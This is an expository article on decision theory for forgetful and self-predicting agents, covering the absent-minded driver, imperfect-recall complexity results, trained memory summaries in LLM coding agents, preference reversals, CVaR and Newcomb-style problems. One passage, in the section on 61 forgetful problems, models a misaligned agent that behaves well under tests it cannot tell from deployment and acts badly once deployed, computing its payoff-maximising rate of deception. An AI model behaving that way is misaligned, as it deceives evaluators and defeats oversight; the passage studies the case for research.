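$$\tfrac{3}{5}(4p - 3p^2) + \tfrac{2}{5}(4 - 3p).$$

This is highest at $p = 1/3$, where it equals 1.8, while keeping to 2/3 gives 1.6. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit averages only 1. Piccione and Rubinstein show that the only rule the driver would have no reason to change on reaching an exit is to exit with probability 5/9, which averages about 1.19.

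The review goes wrong by mixing two policies. It assumes the driver uses the new probability at this exit and any later one, but the 2/5 chance of being at the second exit comes from using the old probability at the first. The driver could not have adopted such a mixed policy in the bar.

### Two consistent ways to reconsider

*Causal decision theory* evaluates an action by what it brings about. On this view, the driver's choice affects only the exit he is at, and he treats his behaviour at the other exit as fixed. He forms his beliefs by counting visits to the exits, as above. Philosophers call such beliefs "thirder", after a puzzle in which a sleeper wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of earlier awakenings. A thirder counts awakenings and so gives heads a probability of one third.

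To test $p = 2/3$, weight each exit by the chance of reaching it, which is 1 for the first and 2/3 for the second:

$$\text{exit: } 1 \times 0 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 4 = \tfrac{8}{3}, \qquad \text{continue: } 1 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{3} \times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1\right) + \tfrac{2}{3} \times 1 = \tfrac{8}{3}.$$

Both actions score the same, so the driver has no reason to depart from his plan. Dividing that score by the expected number of visits, 5/3, gives each action's expected payoff at an exit, $8/5$. For a general $p$, exiting scores $4p$ and continuing scores $4 - 2p$, which are equal only at $p = 2/3$.

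Under *evidential decision theory*, an action is evidence about what the agent does in identical circumstances, so a driver who changes his rule at this exit assumes he makes the same change at the other. The matching "double-halfer" beliefs assign each whole trip its ordinary probability, however many exits it includes. Every trip reaches at least one exit, so reaching one doesn't change these probabilities. The driver therefore maximises $4p - 3p^2$ and again chooses $p = 2/3$.

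Each decision theory needs its own kind of belief. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a fair coin determines whether an agent visits a decision point once or twice. Each visit comes with a bet that pays \$1.10 in the one-visit case and costs \$1 in the two-visit case. An agent that has halfer beliefs and evaluates each decision separately expects to gain 5 cents, so it accepts. But it accepts twice in the two-visit case, so its average result over both cases is a loss of 45 cents. A thirder gives the one-visit case a probability of one third and refuses. An evidential halfer also refuses, because it counts both losses.

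Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry argued that the causal approach is the only correct one, because a driver at one intersection cannot determine what he does at another. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) replied by asking why the driver should not treat a change in his behaviour now as evidence of what he will do when the same circumstances recur. They took no firm position on how to resolve the issue.

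For a trained agent, both kinds of change exist. Sampling an unusual action during an episode changes one occurrence. Updating the weights between episodes changes the rule at every occurrence, like the evidential driver's choice. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, give the equation that connects them:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \pi(a \mid h)} = (\text{expected visits to } h) \times (\text{causal value of } a \text{ at } h).$$

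A small change to the rule affects every visit, but its effect is almost exactly the sum of the effects of changing one visit at a time, because the interaction between changed actions in the same episode is only second order. Following the policy gradient therefore amounts to applying the causal test, even though each update changes the rule at every visit.

### What passing the tests guarantees

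A jointly optimal policy passes both tests. It passes the evidential test because, if changing the rule at one decision point raised the return, the policy would not be optimal. If some action had a higher causal value than the policy's current mixture, shifting a little probability towards that action would raise the return, so every policy that passes the evidential test also passes the causal test. The two tests are the same when the agent is not absentminded.

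Neither implication holds in reverse. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues) extends the highway to three exits. Home is at the third exit and has a payoff of 6; every other outcome has a payoff of 0. If the driver continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his average return is $6p^2(1-p)$. A driver who always exits earns 0, and continuing once would still earn 0 because he would leave at the next exit. Always exiting therefore passes the causal test, but it fails the evidential test because flipping a coin at every exit would earn 0.75, and continuing with probability 2/3 would earn about 0.89.

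A policy can also pass the evidential test and still be poor. In the blind A/B problem, "A, A" passes both tests however high the payoff for "B, B" is, so it can be worse than "B, B" by any amount.

Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that a policy passes the causal test exactly when it is a first-order stationary point of $J$, also called a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker point. Gradient methods are used to find these points, which need not be local maxima. For example, "always exit" on the three-exit highway is a stationary point, although any small probability of continuing would raise the return.

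Finding the best policy is much harder than finding a stationary one. With perfect recall, an algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree. With imperfect recall, the problem is NP-hard, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem is still NP-hard even if the agent is never absentminded, or if it has just one decision point that it may visit repeatedly.

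Forgetful decision problems can express any polynomial over action probabilities. For example, to encode $2x^2y - 3xyz$, let a fair coin pick one of the two terms. If it picks the first, the agent visits decision point $x$ twice and $y$ once, and earns 4 if it chooses "left" every time. If it picks the second, the agent visits $x$, $y$ and $z$ once each, and earns $-6$ if it chooses "left" every time. All other outcomes earn 0. The average return is then the polynomial, with $x$, $y$ and $z$ as the probabilities of choosing "left" at those points. Finding the best policy therefore means finding the polynomial's highest value.

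| Requirement | What it means for $J$ | Computation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Joint optimality | Highest value over all policies | NP-hard, even to within a fixed accuracy |
| Evidential test | Highest value at each decision point, with the others fixed | Polynomial for moderate accuracy if the number of actions per decision point is bounded |
| Causal test | First-order stationary | Polynomial for moderate accuracy |

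"Moderate" means that the computation may grow as a power of $1/\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For exponentially small errors, both tests lead to local-search problems with no known fast general method. Even picking the stationary policy with the highest return is NP-hard, so an agent can't avoid the difficulty by listing the equilibria first.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and some problems have structure that helps. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, look for a proof that no policy can exceed a given return. The driver's problem has a short one:

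$$\tfrac{4}{3} - (4p - 3p^2) = 3\left(p - \tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2.$$

A square is never negative, so no $p$ can earn more than $4/3$. For harder problems, their method searches for longer proofs in stages, and the bounds approach the best possible return. If the agent isn't absentminded, the method reaches the exact answer at a finite stage that depends on the number of decision points. Each stage needs more computation than the last, so the method doesn't contradict the hardness result.

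### Algorithms on 61 forgetful problems

A gradient method might still do well if bad stationary points were rare. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this on 61 problems of three kinds, with decision trees of up to 23 million nodes.

In the first kind, an evaluator tests an agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent can't tell simulation from deployment. In the second, the agent searches a network for members of hidden groups but forgets every unsuccessful pick, as in a game of Battleship in which the player remembers only the hits. The third kind consists of randomly generated trees.

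The first kind shows how a bad stationary point can arise. In one of their examples, a misaligned agent earns 10 for acting badly once deployed and 1 for acting well, and earns nothing if it acts badly in a test. Suppose the evaluator runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with the same probability. If $g$ is the agent's probability of acting well, its average payoff is

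$$(10 - 9g)(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g^2).$$

Always acting badly earns 2, because one agent in five faces no test. The best policy for the agent is to act well about 55% of the time, which earns about 2.43. But the reward initially falls as $g$ rises from 0, so gradient training that starts below about 2% good behaviour ends at always acting badly.

The researchers compared Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, with several methods that only look for stationary points. These included gradient descent, AMSGrad (which adapts its step sizes) and regret matching. For each action, regret matching keeps a running total of how much better that action would have scored than the policy's mixture, then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. The variant RM+ resets negative totals to zero. The researchers ran the stationary-point methods from 12 random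 starting policies on each problem, usually with a four-hour limit, and took the median result.

| Method | Converged within the limits | Reached the best return any method found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| RM+ | 90.2% | 70.5% |

Gurobi finished only on small problems, with at most about 100,000 nodes for simulated tests and 20,000 for the rest. RM+ was often much faster than gradient descent. For example, on a simulation problem with four million nodes, RM+ took 7 minutes and gradient descent took 45. The test setup gave the gradient methods an advantage, because the researchers reported only the best of 4 learning rates for gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad. Regret matching has no settings to tune.

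The returns were better than the theory suggests. On six smaller problems where Gurobi found the best policy, all the other methods typically found it too. They did worse on some random trees. On one with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi had a policy worth 0.69 when time ran out, while gradient descent ended at 0.55 and RM+ at 0.65.

The researchers also constructed cases where gradient descent, regret matching or both end far from the best policy. In one case that can trap both methods, the return is $\frac{1}{\epsilon}(x^k - \epsilon)^2$, where $x$ is a single probability. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $k = 10$, about 79% of random starting points lead to $x = 0$, where the return is 0.1, compared with 8.1 at $x = 1$. In another case, regret matching overshoots on its first step and stays at the worst policy, while gradient descent finds the best one from a nearby starting point.

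In all 61 problems, every decision point had its own probabilities and the algorithms could compute exact gradients. A language model has neither advantage, so these results are better evidence about the structure of problems in which agents forget than about how often agent training gets stuck.

### Language models with shortened histories

An agent that reads its whole history has perfect recall in the formal sense, but in practice it may overlook a fact in a long text. *MaxIM* (2026) gives this as a reason to compress histories even for models with large context windows. Piccione and Rubinstein also counted this kind of failure as imperfect recall. For example, their driver might remember every intersection but be unable to work out that he is at the seventeenth.

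Once software replaces the history with a summary, two episodes with the same summary and recent turns put the agent at the same decision point. The agent can even become absentminded, returning to a decision point within one episode without knowing it. Suppose a repair agent has two fixes that look equally good, but only one works, and its summary leaves out failed attempts. If it chooses deterministically, it may keep trying the wrong fix. If it chooses at random, it finds the right one within three attempts 7 times in 8. A step number in the context would let it alternate between the fixes without remembering anything else.

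A note that the first fix failed would be even better. Piccione and Rubinstein ruled out such aids by assuming that the driver has no external device for keeping track. Language-model agents have such a device, but they must decide what to write in it and how to act on what they read.

### Notes as a coordination problem

Suppose a fault is in file X 60% of the time and in file Y 40% of the time. The agent sees which file has the fault, writes "1" or "2" in a note, and then loses the rest of its context. At the next step it reads the note and edits one file, earning a reward of 1 if it picks the right one. Writing "1" for X and "2" for Y earns the reward if the agent uses the same code when it reads the note. The opposite code works equally well.

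But the two steps can also settle on notes that carry no information. If the writer picks notes at random, the reader does best by always editing X. The writer then gains nothing by writing informative notes, because the reader would edit X anyway. Each rule is optimal given the other, and the agent earns 0.6.

To see whether training would escape, suppose the reader always edits X after "1" and edits Y after "2" with probability $r$. The writer puts "2" with probability $v$ when the fault is in X and $w$ when it is in Y. Then

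$$J = 0.6(1 - vr) + 0.4wr.$$

Let $v$ and $w$ both start at one half. The gradient for $r$ is then $0.4w - 0.6v = -0.1$, so the reader at first learns to ignore "2". Meanwhile, the writer learns to use "2" for Y at a speed proportional to $r$. If $r$ starts above about 0.14, the writer's notes become informative before $r$ reaches zero, and small gradient steps lead to the full return of 1. If $r$ starts lower, it falls to zero and the agent's return stays at 0.6.

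Unlike this agent, a language model has already learned from text that "the fault is in Y" refers to Y, so it is likely to act on such a note from the start. It is therefore unlikely to end up with a code that is useless for everything, but the same trap can occur for particular kinds of information. If summaries seldom list failed commands, the model gets little practice using such lists, and if it uses them poorly, training does little to encourage it to include them.

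### Training agents to write their own memory

Since 2025, researchers have used reinforcement learning to train several systems to write their own memories. In *MEM1* (2025), the agent answers questions by searching the web. At each step it sees only the question, its previous summary, its last query and the result. It then reasons and rewrites the summary, which has to carry everything else forward. *MemAgent* (2025) trained a model to read long texts while overwriting a memory. The model trained on texts of 60,000 tokens and could then handle texts of 3.5 million tokens with a context of only 8,000 tokens. Ablation experiments showed that the reinforcement learning was critical.

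*MemPO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also trains the agent to summarise its own history, and gives credit for each memory according to how effective it proves. The agent's F1 score, a measure of answer accuracy, was 25.98 points higher than the base model's and 7.1 points higher than the previous best method's. It used 67.58% fewer tokens than the base model and 73.12% fewer than the previous best method.

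*CompactionRL* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most informative experiments on the coordination problem. Its coding agent has a context of 64,000 or 80,000 tokens, depending on the model. When fewer than 10,240 tokens remain, the agent writes a summary and continues from that summary and its last two turns. It can do this up to three times per task. The final task reward trains both the summaries and the actions. The researchers gave summaries no separate reward because a hand-designed measure might miss details needed to continue the work.

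An experiment before training changed only the summariser. GLM-4.7-Flash solved 50.5% of a sample of 200 tasks from SWE-bench Verified when it wrote its own summaries, 55.5% with summaries by Qwen3.5-27B, and 49.0% with summaries by Qwen3-30B-A3B. A better rule for writing summaries therefore existed even with GLM-4.7-Flash's way of acting unchanged. The experiment doesn't show whether GLM-4.7-Flash could have adopted that rule without changing its other decisions, because the rule came from another network. The result also suggests that the two models shared a usable convention, since GLM-4.7-Flash worked better from Qwen3.5-27B's summaries than from its own.

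They then trained two models in different ways and tested them on the same tasks and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The scores below are success rates with summarisation switched on.

| Training | GLM-4.7-Flash: SWE-bench | GLM-4.7-Flash: Terminal-Bench | GLM-4.5-Air: SWE-bench | GLM-4.5-Air: Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 50.5% | 13.5% | 59.8% | 21.3% |
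| Actions only, without summaries in training | 48.2% | 12.4% | 62.5% | 23.6% |
| Actions only, with summaries in training | 54.5% | 12.4% | 64.5% | 21.7% |
| Actions and summaries together | 56.0% | 20.2% | 66.4% | 26.2% |

Training without summaries raised GLM-4.7-Flash's SWE-bench score from 47.3% to 52.5% when the agent worked in a single context window. Switching summarisation on then lowered the score to 48.2%, below the untrained model's score with summaries. The agent had learned to act in a way that worked better with a full history but didn't suit the summaries. The larger model didn't have this problem, so the mismatch doesn't always occur.

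Training the summaries as well added 1.5 to 1.9 points on SWE-bench, or three to four tasks out of 200, which is similar to the variation between runs. The gains on Terminal-Bench were larger, at 7.8 and 4.5 points. GLM-4.5-Air's summaries grew longer and more detailed when the reward trained them, and shorter when it trained only the actions. That fits the coordination account, in which writer and reader must both learn that a detail is useful. GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, has since been trained with this method.

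The agent that forgot scored higher than one with a longer memory. GLM-4.5-Air, trained and tested with a 160,000-token window and no summaries, scored 64.0% on SWE-bench and 22.1% on Terminal-Bench, while the agent with trained summaries scored 66.4% and 26.2%. More information can never make the best possible policy worse, but trained policies may not be the best possible. The summarising agent could also work through up to four 80,000-token windows, twice as much text in total.

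### Fixing one side of the convention

Other developers avoid the coordination problem by training only the writer. *MaxIM* trains a summariser while keeping a separate acting agent frozen. *MaxIM* acknowledges that training on the task reward would in principle give the best summariser for that agent, but it argues that in long tasks the reward comes too late and too rarely to show which details mattered. Freezing the reader gives the writer a stable target, but even a perfect writer is then only the best response to that reader, and the pair may perform worse than a writer and reader trained together.

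*SUMONE* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a summariser without the task reward, because that reward ties a summariser to one task or agent. The summariser learns to preserve information by reconstructing hidden parts of recorded histories. Compared with keeping the full context, it cut estimated running costs by about 78% on a web-research benchmark and 75% on SWE-bench Verified, while scores fell by 0.04. It also worked with other models and agent software without further training. The drawback is that its objective rewards recoverable information whether or not the agent's later decisions need it.

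A third approach trains memory to reproduce the decisions an agent would make if it had forgotten nothing. In *REMORY*, Xia, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that a text summary may not support every later decision, so they add a short sequence of learned vectors after it. A separate network learns to generate vectors that make a frozen language model continue roughly as it would with the full history. On a summarisation test, this came close to the full-context score with 5.2% of the input length. The method also preserves the frozen model's mistakes, because it is trained to match what that model would have done.

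Another advantage of vectors over text is that training can pass a gradient through them from the reader back to the writer. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) uses this in an agent that carries a fixed-size summary and overwrites it at regular intervals. Only the reinforcement learning objective trains the summary, and each update traces the effect of every overwrite on later decisions. The agent needs about 250 kilobytes of memory, roughly 1% of what a full history takes after 4,000 steps.

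To check whether the agent used its memory, the researchers cleared the summary, blocked it or replaced it with one from elsewhere, and found that the agent's decisions depended on the summary's contents. Memories that scored similarly at the training length could diverge when the agents ran for longer. But on a task that requires finding a key and later using it at a door, the agent learned more slowly than agents with any other type of memory that solved the task. After the layout changed, it recovered in only about a third of the layouts.

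## Goals and environments that set the best policy against the best decision

Even if an agent remembers everything and can change each decision rule separately, its best policy may include an act that it would do better to avoid when the time comes. This can happen if its goal ranks the same options differently at different times, or if other people or systems respond to its policy before it acts.

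### A preference that reverses

Suppose an agent can take a reward of 10 on day 10 or wait for 15 on day 11, and any reward that isn't immediate counts half. On day 0 both rewards are in the future, so waiting is worth 7.5 and taking the early reward is worth 5. On day 10, taking the early reward is worth 10, while waiting is still worth 7.5. The best plan on day 0 is therefore to wait, but the best act on day 10 is to take the reward, even though the agent has learned nothing in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) classes this as a dynamic choice problem, in which a series of choices turns out badly for someone even though each choice seems right given their concerns.

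Discounting by a constant factor never causes such a reversal. With a factor of 0.9 per day, the later reward is worth 1.35 times the earlier one on both day 0 and day 10. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* that a moving horizon can cause one. On day 0, an agent that counts only the next ten days prefers the reward of 10, because the reward of 15 lies beyond its horizon. On day 10, it prefers to wait for the 15. If the horizon is a fixed final date, the preference doesn't change.

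### Naive, sophisticated and resolute agents

Now suppose that on day 0 the agent can also give up 1 unit of reward to lock in the later reward. Its decision depends on how it treats its own future choice. Decision theorists distinguish three types of agent: naive, resolute and sophisticated (Hey and Lotito, 2007).

| Type | On day 0 | On day 10 | Worth on day 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Declines the lock, expecting to wait | Takes the 10 | 5 |
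| Sophisticated | Pays for the lock, expecting to give in without it | Has to wait | 6.5 |
| Resolute | Declines the lock | Waits, as planned | 7.5 |

The naive agent picks the best plan and wrongly assumes that it will stick to that plan. The sophisticated agent predicts what it will want later and picks the best plan that it will actually follow. The resolute agent follows the plan it chose at the start and does best of the three by the day-0 standard.

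The usual objection to resolute choice is that a past plan gives no reason to act against one's present goal. This objection assumes separability, the principle that the rational choice at a later point is whatever would be rational if the problem began there. Rabinowicz (2020), in *Between Sophistication and Resolution*, defends a third policy for avoiding inconsistency, "wise choice", which does not assume separability.

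### Caring about the worst outcomes

Attitudes to risk can produce the same reversal even in an agent that isn't impatient. *Conditional value-at-risk* (CVaR) is the average of the worst outcomes that make up a chosen share $\alpha$ of the total probability. With $\alpha = 0.1$, an agent judges a gamble by its average outcome in the worst 10% of cases.

*Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) gives an example with two choices. The agent first chooses between a sure loss of 4 and a gamble that gives 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to the second choice. In the second choice, it can stop with 0 or gamble again, getting 1 with probability 0.9 or $-2$ with probability 0.1.

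From the start, reaching the second choice is itself the worst tenth of outcomes. The plan to stop there has a CVaR of 0. The plan to gamble again has a CVaR of

$$\frac{0.09 \times 1 + 0.01 \times (-2)}{0.1} = 0.7,$$

so it is better. But once the agent reaches the second choice, the worst tenth of the new gamble is the loss of 2. Gambling now has a CVaR of $-2$ and stopping has a CVaR of 0, so the agent abandons its plan.

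Averages don't have this problem, because averaging the later averages gives the overall average. *Safety-Aware Optimal Control of Stochastic Systems Using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2018) notes that CVaR lacks this property and describes two remedies: commit to the plan that is best as judged from the start, or change the measure of risk.

Gagne and Dayan compare both remedies with an agent that applies the same $\alpha$ afresh at every step. In their example, this agent behaves naively. The precommitted agent adjusts $\alpha$ as events unfold. At the second choice it raises $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1, so it judges the gamble by its plain average of 0.7 and takes it.

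The *nested* version takes the CVaR of later CVaRs. This makes the agent consistent over time, but only by changing its goal, and the agent can become extremely cautious. Gagne and Dayan add a possible loss of 5 to the second stage, with a probability of one in 10,000 as measured from the start. The worst case carries back through each stage, so the nested agent values the first gamble at $-5$ and accepts the certain loss of 4 instead. A sophisticated agent that kept the original measure would value the first gamble at about $-0.005$ and take it.

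They found the same pattern in a simulated grid, where the reward is 3 for leaving on the right, −2 for leaving on the left, and −15 for falling off the bottom. With $\alpha = 0.18$, the precommitted agent always heads for the right-hand exit, the agent with a fixed $\alpha$ quits once an accident knocks it down a row, and the nested agent quits from the start.

Computing the precommitted policy is difficult. Gagne and Dayan followed a stepwise method that Chow and colleagues published in 2015. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that this method can fail. In one case, it estimates a CVaR of 100 for actions whose true CVaR is 0, and so misses an action with a CVaR of 50. A single policy also may not be optimal for every starting risk level. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) gives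 a problem where a policy that reads the state and the current risk level would have to take three different actions in the same situation to be optimal for three starting levels.

One can also start from a policy and look for goals that fit it. For any policy that no other policy uniformly beats, *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026) constructs risk measures for the later stages that make the rest of the policy optimal at every point. Time consistency is therefore a weak requirement unless someone specifies the later goals in advance.

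### What training on one objective produces

An agent trained on one fixed objective behaves like the resolute agent. Suppose the objective is the day-0 value of the rewards. At the day-10 decision point, waiting adds 7.5 to the objective and taking adds 5, so the gradient increases the probability of waiting. The trained agent waits without needing a lock, and it isn't tempted to take because training never scored the choice by the day-10 goal. Its policy is both jointly and sequentially optimal under the training objective, and the best policy conflicts with the best decision only if an observer applies the day-10 goal.

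Details of the algorithm can change this. Many implementations score an action by the rewards that follow it and restart the discounting at that step. With a constant discount factor this is harmless, because it rescales the values of all actions at a decision point equally. With present bias, taking would score 10 and waiting 7.5 on day 10, so the agent would learn to take. It would also learn that on day 0 the lock scores 6.5 and declining it scores 5, which makes the agent sophisticated. A planning program that makes a new plan at each step under its current goal, assuming it will follow that plan, is naive.

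The repair agent's objective is an average pass rate, which is CVaR with $\alpha = 1$, so none of these differences arise. They would arise if a developer trained it to do well in its worst tenth of episodes.

### Newcomb's problem

Even with a constant goal, the best policy can require an act that lowers reward if the environment responds to the policy itself. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of self-driving cars. If a car drives carefully on randomly chosen days, careful driving looks good because other drivers don't know which days those are. Once everyone knows the cars are always careful, drivers cut them off more often.

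Newcomb's problem isolates this effect. An agent sees a transparent box with \$1,000 and an opaque box with either \$1 million or nothing. It may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already filled the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

In one of Bell and colleagues' versions, the predictor knows the agent's probabilities but not which action it will draw. If the agent takes one box with probability $p$, the opaque box contains 10 with probability $p$, and the transparent box always contains 5. Taking one box is then worth $10p$ and taking both is worth $10p + 5$. The average return is

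$$J(p) = p \times 10p + (1-p)(10p+5) = 5 + 5p.$$

Taking both boxes is better by 5 under every policy, yet the best policy is always to take one.

One-boxing is "optimal given the others" if the prediction changes with the rule, but not if the prediction is held fixed. Always taking one box earns 10. Switching to both boxes would earn 15 if the opaque box stayed full, but it earns 5 if the prediction changes with the rule. The proof that a jointly optimal policy makes no mistakes at visited points doesn't apply here, because it assumed that nothing else in the episode changes with the rule.

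If the predictor works by simulating the agent, the same decision rule runs twice in one episode, as it does for the absent-minded driver. A causal reasoner that can't tell whether it is the simulation, and cares about the real agent's payoff, has to count the effects of its choice in both places. Taking one box in the simulation adds 10 to that payoff, while taking both boxes in reality adds 5, so it takes one box.

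This argument doesn't support the best policy in every case. In an example from *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024), an agent can pay \$1 for one of two boxes or take neither, and a box has value only if a simulation of the agent did not take it. If the real agent and the simulation share random draws, they always make the same choice, so the best policy is to take neither box. But the real agent would always expect to gain by taking the box that the simulation is less likely to take, and the simulation would be indifferent if it believed the real agent took neither. Taking neither therefore doesn't look best to the agent, however it divides its belief between being real and being simulated.

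### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. The driver is good at predicting what people will do and will give the traveller a lift only if he expects to be paid on arrival. Once they reach town, the traveller gains nothing more by paying.

Suppose the lift is worth 1,000 and the payment is 100. If the traveller's policy is to pay with probability $p$, and the driver gives a lift with the same probability, then

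$$J(p) = p\,(1000 - 100p).$$

A traveller who always pays averages 900 and one who never pays gets 0. In town, though, refusing is better by 100.

A traveller who switches from paying to refusing gains 100 on each visit to town, but the driver stops taking them there. The traveller also knows more than the agent in Newcomb's problem, because they have already seen the result of the driver's prediction.

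### Causal and evidential reasoning over many steps

Causal and evidential decision theory differ in what an action tells the agent about a hidden state $s$, such as the contents of the box. If $e$ is the outcome, they give it the probabilities

$$\text{causal: } \sum_s P(s)\,P(e \mid s,a), \qquad \text{evidential: } \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,P(e \mid s,a).$$

If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the expected payoff under evidential reasoning is \$990,000 for taking one box and \$11,000 for taking both. Under causal reasoning, the probability that the box is full is the same for either action, so taking both is always worth \$1,000 more.

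Everitt and colleagues extended both theories to agents that act repeatedly. Each version chooses the action with the highest value at every history, assuming that it will choose in the same way later. They differ in the evidence they use about the hidden state:

| Theory | Belief about the hidden state after history $h$ |
|---|---|
| Sequential causal | $\mu(s \mid h)$ |
| Sequential action-evidential | $\mu(s \mid h, a_t)$ |
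| Sequential policy-evidential | $\mu(s \mid h, \pi_{t:m})$ |

Here $\mu$ is the agent's model of its environment, $a_t$ is its next action, and $\pi_{t:m}$ is its policy from now until its last step $m$. All three theories treat past actions as evidence. Causal theory has only one version because intervening on future actions as well as the next one adds no information about the next observation, as Everitt and colleagues prove.

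The two evidential versions choose differently in a case involving a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent can pay to see a doctor, and later it may meet a kitten. Petting the kitten is pleasant but suggests infection. The policy-evidential agent notes from the start that it would not pet a kitten, concludes that it is probably healthy, and skips the doctor. The action-evidential agent doesn't draw that conclusion until it meets a kitten, so it prefers to see the doctor.

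The policy-evidential agent's reasoning is a poor guide here, because retraining an agent to avoid kittens would not remove a parasite or change its health. By contrast, the prediction in Newcomb's problem depends on the policy, so a developer who retrained the agent to take one box would also change what is in the box. Joint optimality distinguishes these cases because $J$ includes only what would change if the policy changed, whereas conditioning on one's own behaviour treats them alike.

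Evidential agents don't always follow the best policy either. In a variant by Everitt and colleagues, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. Both kinds of evidential agent avoid looking, because they would take both boxes once they knew the contents. For the same reason, none of the three theories recommends paying the driver in Parfit's problem. Once in town, the agent already knows it got the lift, so paying provides no useful evidence about it.

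In another variation, the agent can pay \$300,000 for a contract that will cost it \$2,000 if it takes both boxes. The causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made. It then prefers one box and ends up with about \$700,000, much as the sophisticated agent paid to lock in the later reward. The evidential agents take one box without the contract, so they keep the \$300,000.

### What value-based learners can settle on

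A value-based learner estimates the value of each action and increasingly chooses the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues studied such learners in environments whose rewards and transitions depend on the policy. They call a policy *ratifiable* if every action it uses is the best available, given how the environment responds to that policy. Ratifiability is sequential optimality with the environment's response held fixed.

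They proved that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable in every state the learner keeps visiting. The theorem requires that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action it rates highest. The result holds because, if another action were better under the final policy, a learner with accurate estimates would rate it higher and switch to it.

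In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so the learner can settle on a return of 5 but never on the optimal 10. If the predictor could foresee each action, one-boxing would return 10 and two-boxing 5, and the learner would learn to take one box.

A learner that stops exploring faces a weaker condition, which requires only that the actions it still uses be equally good. Always taking one box satisfies this. But Bell and colleagues also give a problem whose best policy fails even the weaker test. If the agent chooses the first of two actions with probability $p$, the rewards are

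$$R_1 = 1 - 100\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2, \qquad R_2 = -100\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2.$$

The first action is always better by 1, but the best policy chooses it only 50.5% of the time and averages about 0.50. The only ratifiable policy always chooses the first action and averages $-24$.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent picks one of two cities and earns 10 if Death expects it in the other. Choosing each city half the time is both optimal and ratifiable, but a learner that nearly always takes its top-rated action can't represent an even split. Learners whose choice probabilities change gradually as their ratings change found the right mixture in an asymmetric version of the problem, if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. For another problem, with three actions, Bell and colleagues proved that even these learners almost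 surely never converge.

### Training on the policy's own return

Bell and colleagues left policy gradient methods for later work. These methods aim to raise $J$, but the policy gradient theorem assumes that the environment responds only to actions. Applied to Newcomb's problem, its formula gives the slope of $J$ with respect to $p$, the probability of taking one box, as $10p - (10p + 5) = -5$. The true slope is $+5$, because the policy's effect on the contents of the box adds $10$, which the formula omits.

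The same error can make a good agent worse. In Parfit's problem, a traveller that always pays starts with a return of 900. Ordinary gradient training responds only to the fact that episodes with payment return 100 less than those without, so the traveller learns to stop paying and its return falls towards 0.

Basu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Policy Gradient*, add the missing terms to the formula. With $P_\theta$ and $r_\theta$ for the transition probabilities and rewards that the policy brings about, the gradient becomes

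$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(A_t\,(\nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) + \nabla \log P_\theta(s_{t+1} \mid s_t,a_t)) + \nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\big)\Big].$$

In Newcomb's problem, the reward term supplies the missing 10. In Parfit's problem, the transition term supplies the missing value by accounting for the lifts that the agent gets because it is willing to pay.

Basu and colleagues work in performative reinforcement learning. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced the field's two main standards for policies. A *performatively optimal* policy has the highest return when the environment responds to it, so it is jointly optimal. A *performatively stable* policy is the best one for the environment it brings about, with that environment held fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the optimal policy is always to take one box, while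 always taking both is stable.

In each round of repeated retraining, the developer deploys the agent, observes how the environment has changed, and optimises for that environment as if it were permanent. Mandal and colleagues proved that this process reaches a stable policy for a suitably regularised objective if the environment doesn't respond too sharply to the deployed policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) showed that a weaker, local form of stability is attainable without any assumption about the environment's response, if the developer deploys a mixture of policies and draws one for each episode. Full stability can be unattainable even with mixtures. Both forms of stability ignore how the environment would respond to a rival policy, so a learner can satisfy both and still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

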